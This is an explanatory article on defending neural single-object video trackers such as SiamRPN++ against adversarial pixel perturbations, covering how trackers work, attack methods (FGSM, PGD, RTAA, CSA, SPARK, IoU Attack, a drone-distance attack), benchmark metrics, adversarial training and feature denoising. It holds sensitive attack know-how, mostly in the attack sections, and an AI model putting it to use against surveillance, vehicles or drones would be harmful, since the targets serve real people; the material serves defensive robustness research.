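# Defending single-object visual trackers against adversarial perturbations: adversarial training and input purification

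## How a single-object tracker works and how perturbed frames break it

Single-object visual tracking is the task of following one object through a video, given only a box around it in the first frame. The object can be anything, such as a car, a face or one runner in a crowd. The tracker, now usually a neural network, has to output a box around the same object in every later frame, and for most uses it has to do this in real time. Video surveillance, self-driving cars and drones that follow a person or vehicle all depend on this kind of tracking.

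Like other neural networks, trackers can fail when someone who knows how the network responds adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels computed to cause failure and often too faint for a viewer to notice. *Robust Deep Object Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that changed no pixel by more than 10 of its 255 brightness levels but lowered a strong tracker's score on a standard set of 100 videos from 0.695 to 0.038. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 0.667. So the damage comes almost entirely from the pattern of the changes rather than their size, and a defence has to break that pattern or make the tracker insensitive to it. Where a defence can do this depends on how the tracker processes a frame.

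### One frame through SiamRPN++

*SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the tracker that many later attack and defence papers test on. It is a Siamese tracker, which runs two image crops through the same network and compares the results.

The first crop is the template, which shows the tracker what to find. It is cut from the first frame around the given box and resized to 127 × 127 pixels. The second is the search region, 255 × 255 pixels, cut from the current frame around the last predicted position. A target generally moves little between adjacent frames (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*), so most trackers skip the rest of the image. The area the search region covers grows and shrinks with the last predicted box.

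Both crops go through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, which turns each into a grid of feature vectors. The tracker then matches the two grids. In the basic Siamese design the matching function is

$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) * \varphi(x) + b$$

where $z$ is the template, $x$ the search region, $\varphi$ the shared feature extractor and $b$ an offset. The star stands for cross-correlation: the template's features slide across those of the search region, and at each position the sum of products measures how alike the two are. SiamRPN++ does this separately for each of 256 feature channels, so it gets 256 similarity maps where the basic design gets one. It also repeats the matching on features from three depths of the network and adds up the resulting predictions with learned weights.

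Two small sub-networks, a classification branch and a regression branch, process the similarity maps. They evaluate five preset box shapes ("anchors") at each position on a 25 × 25 grid, for a total of 3,125 candidate boxes per frame. For each candidate, the classification branch outputs a target score and a background score, and the regression branch outputs four numbers, two to shift the box's centre and two to rescale its width and height. The tracker picks the candidate with the highest target score, applies its four numbers, and reports the result as the box for this frame, which also determines the next crop.

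One more step comes just before the choice. Siamese trackers favour candidates near the middle of the search region, because a similar-looking object far from the last position is probably a different object. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *STA*, write the adjusted score as

$$s_{\text{final}} = (1-c)\,s + c\left[0.5 + 0.5\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{M-1}\right)\right]$$

with $s$ the raw score, $d$ the distance from the centre, $M$ the size of the score map and $c$ the weight of this "cosine window".

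The template needs processing only once per video. Li et al. (2018), in *High Performance Visual Tracking with Siamese Region Proposal Network*, exploited this in SiamRPN, which ran at 160 frames per second and was the direct predecessor of SiamRPN++. Reusing the template also makes the tracker less secure, because a corrupted template stays in use until the video ends. Chen et al. (2020), in *One Shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking With Dual Attention*, perturbed only the target patch in the first frame, and leading trackers then lost the target in later frames.

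Training fits both branches at once. The loss is the sum

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{reg}}$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classification branch gives to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot. The second applies the smooth L1 function to each of the four box errors $d_x, d_y, d_w, d_h$:

$$\text{smooth}_{L1}(d,\sigma) = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\sigma^2 d^2 & \text{if } |d| < 1/\sigma^2 \\ |d| - 1/(2\sigma^2) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

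Small errors count quadratically and large ones linearly, which stops a few badly placed boxes from dominating the training; $\sigma$ sets the changeover point. An attacker can hold the tracker's weights fixed and change the pixels to raise the loss $L$. A defender can then train a network to lower $L$ on those same pixels, as Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) do in *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks*.

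Other trackers change parts of this scheme. TransT, a transformer tracker, keeps a classification and a regression branch but replaces the sliding comparison with attention, which lets the network learn which parts of the two crops to relate to each other. RT-MDNet and DiMP update online, using samples collected from earlier frames to adjust their model of the target as the video runs. RT-MDNet's network has no regression branch.

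Updating the model did not help much in the experiments of Jia and colleagues (2024), although it could let the model adapt to the perturbation. Under attack, the success score (defined below) fell from 0.643 to 0.131 for RT-MDNet, from 0.686 to 0.064 for DiMP and from 0.689 to 0.164 for TransT. RT-MDNet was updating on perturbed frames, so the attack also corrupted the samples it learned from.

### Why one wrong box leads to another

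A tracker's mistake in one frame shifts the crop it searches in the next, whereas an image classifier's mistake affects only that image. If a perturbation moves the predicted box slightly to the left, the next search region is also too far left. The target then appears right of centre, where the cosine window penalises it and favours whatever is in the middle.

The formula above shows how much this can matter. A rival at distance $d'$ beats the target at distance $d$ whenever the target's lead in raw score is smaller than

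$$\frac{0.5\,c}{1-c}\left[\cos\left(\frac{2\pi d'}{M-1}\right) - \cos\left(\frac{2\pi d}{M-1}\right)\right]$$

With an illustrative $c = 0.4$, a target halfway to the edge needs a raw score 0.33 higher than that of a rival at the centre. In one example from Wu and colleagues (2019), the unperturbed car peaks at about 0.8, which is more than enough for that lead. An adversarial texture on the car lowers the peak to about 0.32, so the target would lose even to background at the centre with a raw score of zero.

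Errors in size feed back in the same way. If the predicted box shrinks, the next search region covers less of the scene, and a moving target leaves it sooner. Once the target is outside, the tracker cannot find it, because the crop contains none of its pixels. Yan and colleagues show a case where the tracker recovers the target only because the target happens to return to its old position. An attacker therefore does not need to cause a large error in any single frame. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks for Visual Object Tracking*, Liang, Wei and colleagues (2020) design their attack around small offsets that add up until the tracker loses the target.

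Most trackers use the box predicted in one frame to place the search region in the next, because a small region takes less computation to search and keeps lookalikes out. The tracker in *GlobalTrack* searches the whole frame every time and applies no penalty for changes of position, so a wrong box in one frame does not misplace the search region in the next.

Jia and colleagues (2024) observe that a tracker whose box has just lost all overlap with the target will recover if the following frames are clean, so they count the target as completely lost only after five consecutive frames without overlap. On the 100-video set, SiamRPN++ reached that point after an average of 34 frames when perturbations were computed afresh for each frame, and after 316 when one fixed perturbation was added to every frame. A defence therefore probably does not have to repair every frame perfectly, as long as it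 keeps the target inside the search region.

### How an attacker computes a perturbation

The size limit on a perturbation is its budget, usually written $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the common form of the limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which says that no single pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, often written 10/255, allows each value to move by about 4% of its range. A tracker takes two inputs, so Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks on Siamese Visual*, write two budgets, one for the template and one for the search region.

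The basic tool for spending the budget is the gradient-sign step, known as FGSM (fast gradient sign method):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x)\right)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x L$ at each pixel value shows whether increasing that value would increase the loss. The attacker ignores the gradient's magnitude and changes each value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. This takes one backward pass through the network.

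The repeated form takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{m+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left[x_m + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_m)\right)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. This method is known as the basic iterative method (BIM) or projected gradient descent (PGD), which differ slightly. With $\alpha = \epsilon/M$ for $M$ steps, the projection is unnecessary because the steps together cannot exceed $\epsilon$.

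Attacks succeed much more often when they take several gradient steps per frame, so single-step attacks alone are a weak test of a defence. In *SPARK*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2019) tried to move a SiamRPN tracker's box to positions they chose. They succeeded 8.0% of the time with one gradient-sign step per frame and 69.6% with ten, while the attack time rose from 56 to 326 milliseconds per frame.

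A targeted attack drags the box along a path the attacker chooses, while an untargeted attack only has to make the tracker lose the object. Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the full network, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the network's scores or its final output, or has no access at all and computes the perturbation on a different tracker, hoping it transfers.

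Five attacks come up again and again in tests of defences.

RTAA, named after the paper *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2020), is a white-box attack that targets both branches with repeated gradient-sign steps. It pushes the classification branch towards swapped target and background labels, and the regression branch towards a randomly shifted and rescaled box. It starts each frame from the previous frame's perturbation.

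CSA, the cooling-shrinking attack of Yan and colleagues, trains a separate network to produce, in one pass, a perturbation that lowers ("cools") the classification scores where the target is and shrinks the predicted box. One version perturbs the template and another perturbs the search region.

SPARK, from Guo and colleagues, adds a small increment in each frame to those from earlier frames. On the box-dragging task above, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, using an average of 2.25 steps per frame.

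*IoU Attack* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a black-box attack that uses only the tracker's predicted boxes. It tries random perturbations and keeps the one whose predicted box overlaps least with the boxes the tracker predicts on the clean current and previous frames.

Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the diminishing-feature attack (DFA) as minimising the difference between the target and its background in feature space, which makes the two look alike to the network.

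These attacks differ widely in strength. On the 100-video set, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured SiamRPN++ at 0.038 under their own extended version of RTAA, 0.346 under CSA, 0.473 under SPARK and 0.499 under IoU Attack. The extended RTAA was the strongest but slow, cutting processing from 75 frames per second to 1.8 on their graphics card. At that speed it worked as a stress test on recorded video but could not have kept up with a live camera. CSA needs only a single pass, which makes it much closer to something an attacker could run live.

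Tests of defences also differ in whether the attack takes the defence into account. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the undefended tracker, and the experimenter then applies it to the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the perturbation with the defence in mind, for instance by computing gradients through the tracker and defence together. Non-adaptive tests tend to overstate how well a defence works. When Wu and colleagues (2024) retrained CSA against their defended tracker, the defence recovered less of the lost performance.

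### Measuring the damage and the repair

Most results come from four families of test videos. OTB100 has 100 sequences. The VOT sets come from a yearly tracking challenge, and the 2016, 2018 and 2019 editions have 60 sequences each. UAV123 has 123 sequences filmed from low-flying drones. LaSOT is the largest, with 1,400 videos, of which 280 are for testing. Its videos average more than 2,500 frames.

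The main measure on OTB100, UAV123 and LaSOT is the success score. It is based on the overlap, or IoU (intersection over union), in each frame, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Plotting the share of frames whose overlap exceeds each threshold from 0 to 1 gives a curve, and the success score is the area under it. Precision is the share of frames in which the predicted centre lies within a set distance of the true one, usually 20 pixels. It ignores box size, so an attack that only shrinks the box without moving its centre would hurt success far more than precision.

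VOT's software, by contrast, restarts the tracker after it loses the target. Accuracy is the average overlap while the tracker is on the target. Robustness measures how often the tracker loses the target, so lower is better. For SiamRPN++ on VOT2019, Jia and colleagues (2021) report a robustness of 0.472 with 94 losses and 1.575 with 314, which is consistent with robustness being the number of losses per hundred frames. The main score, expected average overlap (EAO), combines overlap and losses.

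The restarts can hide an attack if accuracy is the only measure used. In the VOT2018 tests of Jia and colleagues (2024), accuracy for SiamRPN++ fell modestly, from 0.601 to 0.500, while robustness went from 0.234 to 1.681. The tracker had been losing the target about every 430 frames, and under attack it lost it about every 60.

The same paper gives SiamRPN++ scores on all four families:

| Test set | Score | Clean | Random noise | Under attack |
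|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | success | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.038 |
| VOT2018 | EAO | 0.415 | 0.284 | 0.082 |
| UAV123 | success | 0.606 | 0.596 | 0.043 |
| LaSOT | success | 0.494 | 0.462 | 0.038 |

Random noise alone has an unusually large effect on VOT2018, where it lowers EAO by almost a third, so some of the EAO a defence recovers there may come from ordinary noise removal.

To compare defences one needs a common yardstick, and the recovered share is a convenient one:

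$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{defended} - \text{attacked}}{\text{clean} - \text{attacked}}$$

The recovered share runs from 0%, if the defence did nothing, to 100%, if it undid all the damage. When Jia and colleagues (2024) applied their own defence to the attacked OTB100 videos, SiamRPN++'s score rose from 0.038 to 0.413. Its score without the attack was 0.695, so the recovered share is (0.413 − 0.038) / (0.695 − 0.038), or 57%.

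Papers seldom report the recovered share, and the figures they give instead can mislead. Some give the defended score as a percentage of the clean score, which credits the defence with accuracy the attack never removed. Others give the gain relative to the attacked score. Wu and colleagues (2024) report a 26% improvement against CSA on the template, from 0.527 to 0.665. With their clean score of 0.695, that is a recovered share of 82%, a much better result than "26%" suggests. But the attack had done only mild damage, and recovering 82% of a small loss is easier than recovering 57% of a near-total one, so a recovered share is hard to interpret without the attacked score.

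The clean score also has to come from the same experiment as the attacked and defended scores. Li and colleagues (2019) reported an EAO of 0.414 for SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, whereas Wu and colleagues (2024) measured 0.352 for the version they defended. Their defence of the template against CSA raised EAO from 0.123 to 0.279. This recovers 68% of the EAO lost to the attack when measured against their own clean score, but 54% when measured against the one from 2019.

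Mixing up metrics causes worse errors. Jia and colleagues (2020) write that their defence brought the success score of the tracker DaSiamRPN from 0.050 back to 0.721, but its clean score was 0.655, so the defence would have recovered 111% of the lost score. A few lines later they give the same tracker a clean score of 0.880, so the 0.721 is almost certainly a precision figure.

### Where a defence can act

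A defender can change the tracker's weights, features, input or output. Training on perturbed frames adjusts the weights so that the gradient-sign step is less effective. Extra layers can damp the disturbance in the features after the backbone has processed the crops and before the matching amplifies it. Input defenses leave the tracker unchanged and instead pass each crop through a cleaning network, estimate the perturbation and subtract it, or rebuild the frame using earlier ones. At the output, disagreement between frames can reveal an attack even when the pixels have not been repaired, because real objects move smoothly and perturbed predictions often do not.

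## Training the tracker on perturbed frames

In adversarial training, an attack perturbs the tracker's input crops during training, and the network learns to find the target despite the perturbations. This changes the tracker's weights but not its architecture, so it runs at the same speed as before. However, training takes longer, and the tracker often performs somewhat worse on clean video.

### The min-max objective

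The method comes from image classification. Jia and colleagues (2024) distinguish two versions of it. Tramèr et al. (2018) add perturbed images to the original training set and retrain, while Madry et al. (2018) train on perturbed images only and treat the training as a min-max problem. For a classifier with weights $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$, that problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\right]$$

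In the inner maximisation, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The defender then adjusts the weights in the outer minimisation to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training data.

A tracker has two inputs, the template $z$ and the search region $x$, and two losses. Its version of the problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta_z\|_\infty\le\epsilon_z\\ \|\delta_x\|_\infty\le\epsilon_x}} L_{\text{cls}}(z+\delta_z,\,x+\delta_x,\,p_c;\,\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{reg}}(z+\delta_z,\,x+\delta_x,\,p_r;\,\theta)\right]$$

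where $p_c$ holds the correct target and background labels, $p_r$ the correct box corrections, and $\lambda$ sets how much the regression loss counts. With $\epsilon_z=0$ the attacker can touch only the search region. Dropping the second term from the maximisation gives an attacker who cares only about classification.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training uses an approximation, either one gradient-sign step (FGSM) or several (PGD). With ten PGD steps, one round of training goes like this:

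1. Draw two frames from the same training video. Cut a template from one and a search region from the other, and work out from the true box which candidates cover the target and what corrections they need.
2. Add a little random noise to both crops, within their budgets.
3. Run the tracker, compute the combined loss, and propagate its gradient back to the pixels. Use it to take one PGD step on both crops, keeping the pixel values within the valid brightness range. Do this ten times without touching the weights.
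4. Run the tracker once more on the perturbed crops, with the correct labels. This time propagate the gradient to the weights and update them so that the loss falls. Then discard the perturbation, because the next round needs one computed against the new weights.

Ordinary training takes one forward and backward pass per round and this method takes eleven, so a one-day training run would take about eleven days. FGSM needs only two passes. Many schemes also train on clean pairs to protect clean accuracy, so a weighted sum of the clean and perturbed losses replaces the bracket above. Wu and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of training for a separate cleaning network and leave the tracker's weights unchanged.

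### Which crop to perturb

A classifier has only one image to perturb, whereas a tracker has both a template and search regions. Yan and colleagues found that attacking the template alone did less damage than attacking the search regions, which they attribute to how hard it is to deceive a tracker with faint noise on a single initial crop. Jia and colleagues (2024) compute gradients only for the search region when they attack SiamRPN++. An attacker who gains access to the video after the first frame can perturb only the search regions. These points favour focusing the training on the search region.

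There are still reasons to include the template. The one-shot attack described earlier succeeded through the template alone. An attacker who controls both crops can also make the two perturbations work together. Suppose the perturbations change the template's features by $a$ and the search region's features by $b$. Cross-correlation is linear in each input, so the similarity map becomes

$$(\varphi(z)+a)*(\varphi(x)+b)=\varphi(z)*\varphi(x)+\varphi(z)*b+a*\varphi(x)+a*b$$

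Training on perturbed search regions alone exposes the network only to the $\varphi(z)*b$ error, because $a$ is zero throughout and the last two terms vanish. The shared feature extractor should help, since weights that keep $b$ small will probably keep $a$ fairly small too, but this training includes no check that they do.

### Which loss to attack

Jia and colleagues (2024) attacked the classification and regression branches of SiamRPN++, separately and together, on OTB100 and UAV123. Attacking the regression branch hurt tracking more than attacking the classification branch, and attacking both hurt it most. This is probably because a classification attack has to mislead the tracker about many candidates at once, whereas a regression attack can leave the winning candidate in place and distort its bounding box.

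A toy tracker shows what can go wrong when the training examples raise only the classification loss. Let one pixel value $p$ control the target score and another, $q$, control the width of the box. Both are zero in the clean crop, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.1. The probability that the winning candidate is the target is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}},\qquad m=2+8p$$

and the box comes out at $e^{d}$ times its true width, with $d=-0.1+6q$. The 8 and the 6 are weights that training can change. With cross-entropy for the first branch and the smooth L1 loss (with $\sigma=1$) for the second, the numbers are:

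| Crop | $p$ | $q$ | Target probability | Classification loss | Box width / true width | Regression loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Attack on classification only | −0.1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.263 | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Attack on both losses | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.77 | 0.263 | 0.50 | 0.245 |

In the second row, the attacker leaves $q$ at 0 because it does not affect the target score. The gradient of the regression loss with respect to the weight 6 is $d \cdot q$, so it is also zero. Training on such examples therefore reduces the weight 8 but does not change the weight 6, however long it continues. An attacker who then changes only $q$ can shrink the box to half the true width, while the tracker still gives its candidate a target probability of 0.88. In the third row, the same gradient is $(-0.7)(-0.1)=0.07$, so the update reduces the weight 6 and makes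 the box less sensitive to $q$.

A shrunken box can do harm even when it stays on the target. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) attacks drones that follow a person at a fixed distance by keeping the box at a constant size. When the box shrinks, the drone flies closer to compensate, and a box at half its proper size halves the distance.

In a real network the two branches share a backbone, so a perturbation aimed at one usually disturbs the other, and the exposure is only partial. Adding the two losses does not fully remove it. A sign step moves each pixel in the direction set by the larger gradient, so where the two gradients have opposite signs, the smaller one has no effect on the step. The regression gradient also starts out weak when the clean box is nearly right. In the toy example, the regression gradient with respect to $q$ grows from 0.6 in the clean crop to 4.2 at the end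 of the attack, while the classification gradient with respect to $p$ rises only from about 0.95 to 1.85. Single-step training computes its one gradient at or near the clean crop, so it probably underweights the regression branch. Multi-step training gives the regression gradient time to grow.

### Training on pairs, tracking through videos

The larger mismatch with classification is in time. Each training round uses an isolated pair of crops, with a search region that the trainer cuts from a known place. In a video, the tracker's own last box decides the crop. An objective that matched the real task would be closer to

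$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L\big(z,\;C(I_t,b_{t-1})+\delta_t;\;\theta\big)\right]$$

where $I_t$ is frame $t$, $b_{t-1}$ the box the tracker predicted in the previous frame, and $C$ the operation that cuts out the search region. For brevity, $L$ is the sum of both losses and the template is clean. The attacker can now accept a small loss in one frame if it puts the next crop in a worse place. Optimising this directly means running the attack through whole clips for every update, and the gradient has to pass through the cropping as well. Training on pairs avoids that expense by treating every frame as if the tracker had arrived there safely.

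One consequence is that the attack in training is weaker than the attack in use. Jia and colleagues (2024) start each frame from the perturbation they found for the previous frame:

$$I^t_1 \leftarrow I^t_1+\left(I^{t-1}_M-I^{t-1}_1\right)$$

Here $I^{t}_1$ is frame $t$ before the attack's $M$ steps and $I^{t}_M$ is the result after them. Neighbouring frames look similar, so the perturbation keeps improving from one frame to the next. Their tests confirm that this version lowers accuracy more than attacking each frame separately. With ten steps per frame, a perturbation has been refined for thirty steps by the third attacked frame, while a tracker trained on isolated pairs has seen only perturbations built from scratch in ten steps.

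Gains on single pairs also may not carry over to a video score, so the trained tracker needs to be tested on full videos. On LaSOT, Jia and colleagues found that their attack made SiamRPN++ lose the target completely after 61 frames on average. If training halved the drift in each frame, that time would double to about 120 frames. The videos average more than 2,500 frames, so the tracker would still be lost for over 95% of a typical one. But even a modest reduction in drift could have a large effect if it let the tracker correct the remaining drift every time, because the tracker might then never lose the target.

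### Fine-tuning SiamRPN++ and attacking it again

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *LRR*, ran such tests on the widest set of attacks. Their paper is mainly about a purification method, and they fine-tuned trackers as a baseline for it. They trained two versions of SiamRPN++, with ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2 as backbones, on a mixture of clean and perturbed examples. FGSM produced the perturbed examples for one set of trackers, PGD for another, and CSA's generator network for a third. They then attacked every tracker with RTAA, IoU Attack, CSA and SPARK, and averaged the results over three trials.

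For the ResNet-50 version on OTB100, precision in percent came out as follows:

| Training | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| FGSM examples | 85.1 | 53.5 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 69.6 |
| PGD examples | 81.8 | 50.2 | 76.8 | 62.3 | 61.0 |
| CSA examples | 84.3 | 52.2 | 77.2 | 80.9 | 65.1 |

The tracker trained on CSA examples and tested against CSA has by far the best result. Its precision rises from 47.2 without the defence to 80.9, which recovers 76% of the precision lost to the attack. Under RTAA, the same tracker's precision rises from 32.7 to 52.2, recovering 33%, but under SPARK it falls from 69.8 to 65.1.

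The 76% should be discounted somewhat because Chen and colleagues attacked with CSA's released, pre-trained generator. This fixed generator maps each crop to one perturbation, so training on its output involves no search for the worst case, and the tracker can learn to ignore one family of textures. Their difference images show that CSA, IoU Attack and SPARK leave visibly different textures on a frame. An attacker who retrained the generator against the fine-tuned tracker might find a new texture that works. RTAA, SPARK and IoU Attack compute their perturbations during tracking, so they can adjust to the new weights from the first frame.

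The specialisation is clearer on the other two test sets. On UAV123, the CSA-trained tracker recovers 84% of its lost precision under CSA but only 5% under RTAA. On VOT2019, it recovers 34% of its lost EAO under CSA and 5% under RTAA. Training on CSA examples even made the MobileNetV2 version more vulnerable to IoU Attack. Its precision under that attack dropped from 67.8 to 60.2 on OTB100 and from 66.2 to 56.4 on UAV123, and its EAO on VOT2019 dropped from 0.125 to 0.097.

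Adversarial training helps least against SPARK. The PGD-trained trackers did worse under this attack than the ordinary ones in all six combinations of backbone and test set. On OTB100, lost clean accuracy accounts for this. The ordinary ResNet-50 tracker drops 21.6 points under SPARK and the PGD-trained one drops 20.8, but the PGD-trained one starts almost ten points lower. Lost clean accuracy doesn't explain the result on UAV123, where PGD training left clean precision practically unchanged (79.4 against 79.5) but the drop under SPARK grew from 38.7 points to 42.4. SPARK is a targeted attack, so it has to make some wrong place look like the target. PGD training as Chen and colleagues describe it teaches the tracker to resist perturbations that raise its training loss in any way, and those may seldom resemble SPARK's.

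The figures Chen and colleagues report do not quite fit their summary, which calls their baselines marginally successful against IoU Attack and CSA and ineffective against RTAA and SPARK. On OTB100, fine-tuning improved the ResNet-50 tracker by 17 to 21 points under RTAA but by less than 2 under IoU Attack, which had done much less damage to begin with. The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from the PGD-trained ResNet-50 tracker on UAV123. It recovers 38% of the loss under RTAA and 68% under CSA, an attack not used in its training, with almost no drop in clean precision.

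FGSM training gave a higher score under RTAA than PGD training in four of the six combinations. This is surprising because RTAA works much like PGD, here with ten steps per frame and a budget of 10/255. Chen and colleagues do not report the budget or number of steps used in training, or the length of the fine-tuning, any of which could be responsible. The scores come from a single fine-tuning recipe, and a better-tuned one might do better. The purification methods scored much higher in the same experiment, but the attacks were computed on the tracker alone, which favours a purifier over a retrained tracker.

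Jia and colleagues (2024) also tested adversarial training as a baseline against their own stronger attack. Adversarial training raised the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 from 0.038 to 0.268, a recovered share of 35%, and its precision from 0.033 to 0.318, a recovered share of 33%.

These are close to the 30% to 35% that the three kinds of fine-tuning recovered under RTAA in Chen and colleagues' OTB100 test, even though RTAA left the ordinary tracker with a precision of 32.7% in one experiment and an extended version of RTAA left 3.3% in the other. The agreement may be partly luck, given how much the results of the same fine-tuning varied across test sets. About two-thirds of the damage remained in both experiments, and a precision of 0.318 is still far too low for usable tracking. Plain Gaussian blur, with no retraining, reached a success score of 0.340 in the same comparison.

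### Keeping clean and perturbed features close

Both experiments used adversarial training as a general-purpose baseline. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no adversarial training specific to single-object trackers. They argued that existing methods mainly target misclassification and are hard to adapt because attacks on trackers have different objectives. *Improving adversarial robustness of visual trackers via feature regularized adversarial training* (Wu, Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a tracker-specific training framework designed around the tracker's two input images.

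They start from the observation that when a clean crop and its perturbed copy go through the same convolutional network, their features move apart at several convolutional scales, from fine detail to coarse layout. Simple arithmetic suggests why a faint perturbation can do this. A filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 adds up 147 weighted inputs (7 × 7 pixels in three colours). If an attacker chooses the sign of every pixel change to match the filter's weight, all 147 contributions add up. With random signs they mostly cancel, and the typical total is about $\sqrt{147}\approx 12$ times smaller. No perturbation can match every filter at every position, but a partial match is enough, and the same effect can occur again in later layers.

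The remedy of Wu and colleagues (2026) is a feature regularisation loss, an extra training term that pulls the two sets of features back together. In its simplest form, a loss of this kind is

$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_{l} w_l\,\big\|\varphi_l(x+\delta_x)-\varphi_l(x)\big\|_2^2$$

where $\varphi_l$ stands for the features at scale $l$ and $w_l$ for the weight of that scale, with a matching term for the template. The tracking loss has to stay in the objective beside it. On its own, the alignment loss has a useless perfect solution, a network that outputs the same features for every image.

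Small feature changes limit what any attack can do to the matching. Take a single position in the search region, and let $\varphi(x)$ stand for the features the tracker compares with the template there. If the perturbation changes them by a vector of length at most $r$, the similarity score changes by

$$\big|\varphi(z)\cdot\big(\varphi(x+\delta_x)-\varphi(x)\big)\big|\le\|\varphi(z)\|\,r$$

This holds whether the attacker wants to lower the target's score, raise a rival's or distort the box, because both branches use the similarity maps. Aligned features could therefore avoid the specialisation seen with CSA examples. But training reduces $r$ only for the perturbations it finds. The inequality still holds for the other perturbations within the budget, although nobody has measured $r$ for them.

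How the training finds its perturbations therefore matters a good deal, and Wu and colleagues (2026) use the feature regularisation loss to guide that search as well. A direct way to do so is to let the attacker maximise the distance between clean and perturbed features:

$$(\delta_z,\delta_x)=\arg\max\ L_{\text{align}}\quad\text{within the two budgets}$$

The defender then updates the weights to reduce both this distance and the tracking loss. This attacker needs no labels and doesn't have to choose between the two branches. In the toy tracker above, it would move $q$ as well as $p$, because both change what the network computes, so training would now affect the weight of 6. The search must start from random noise because at $\delta=0$ the distance and its gradient are both zero, so a sign step has no direction.

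Wu and colleagues (2026) cite a related method for classifiers, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019), which trains on the clean loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its perturbed copy, and looks for the perturbation that makes this difference largest. Comparing features several layers earlier suits a tracker, because its final output is thousands of scores and box corrections. However, a large change in features is not always harmful, so some of the training effort will go into perturbations that no attacker would use. In the toy tracker, for example, moving $p$ upwards changes the features just as much as moving it downwards, but makes the tracker more confident in the right candidate.

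Wu and colleagues (2026) report that their method performed best among those they compared under adaptive attack, carried over to trackers with different architectures, and lost limited accuracy on clean video. An adaptive attack is easy to define for this kind of defence because there is no separate module to get around. The attacker computes the perturbation on the trained weights or, for an attack like CSA, retrains the generator against them. Ranking first does not establish how much of the lost accuracy the tracker recovers. The earlier fine-tuning is easy to beat, since it recovered about a third on OTB100 under RTAA and its extended version.

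## Removing noise from the tracker's internal features

Wu and colleagues (2026) use feature-regularised training to teach a tracker's existing layers to produce similar features for clean and perturbed crops. Another option is to add layers that remove noise from the features before the tracker compares the template with the search region. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced such layers for image classifiers. No published work appears to have tested this method in a standard single-object tracker, so the case for using it there rests on the classifier results and a few related defences.

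### How faint pixel changes lead to false matches

An attacker's budget limits the change to each pixel but not the change to the features. Xie and colleagues (2018) compared feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 for clean photographs and perturbed copies. The maps for the clean photographs were active mainly around the object, while those for the perturbed copies were also active across irrelevant background. The disturbance grows from layer to layer. If it started at 4% of the signal and that proportion grew by a factor of 1.3 at each of 12 layers, it would end at 93%.

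In a tracker, these false activations directly affect the matching. Suppose the template's features at one position are (3, 1). The target in the search region has the same features, so its similarity score is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, while a patch of background with features (0, 2) scores 2. If a perturbation changes the target's features to (2, 1) and the background's to (2, 2), the target scores 7 and the background 8, so the tracker picks the background. A denoiser doesn't have to restore the clean features exactly to correct this. Removing half of each change would raise the target's score to 8.5 and lower the background's to 5, so the tracker would pick the target again.

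### The denoising block

The block takes a feature map with one vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ and processes it in three steps.

1. It replaces each vector with a weighted mean of the vectors at all positions, known as a non-local mean:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_j f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Here $f$ measures how similar two positions are and $\mathcal{C}$ normalises the weights. In the best-performing version, $f$ is the exponential of a scaled dot product between learned projections of the two vectors, and the weights sum to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention in a transformer.

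2. A 1×1 convolution multiplies each averaged vector by a learned matrix $W$. It mixes the channels at a position without looking at its neighbours.

3. A residual connection adds the result to the original vector, so the block outputs $x_i+Wy_i$.

If a false activation appears on a patch of grass, the patch probably still resembles the rest of the grass in most channels. The average then comes mainly from other patches of grass, where that activation is weaker. But averaging also blurs real detail, so the block keeps the original vector.

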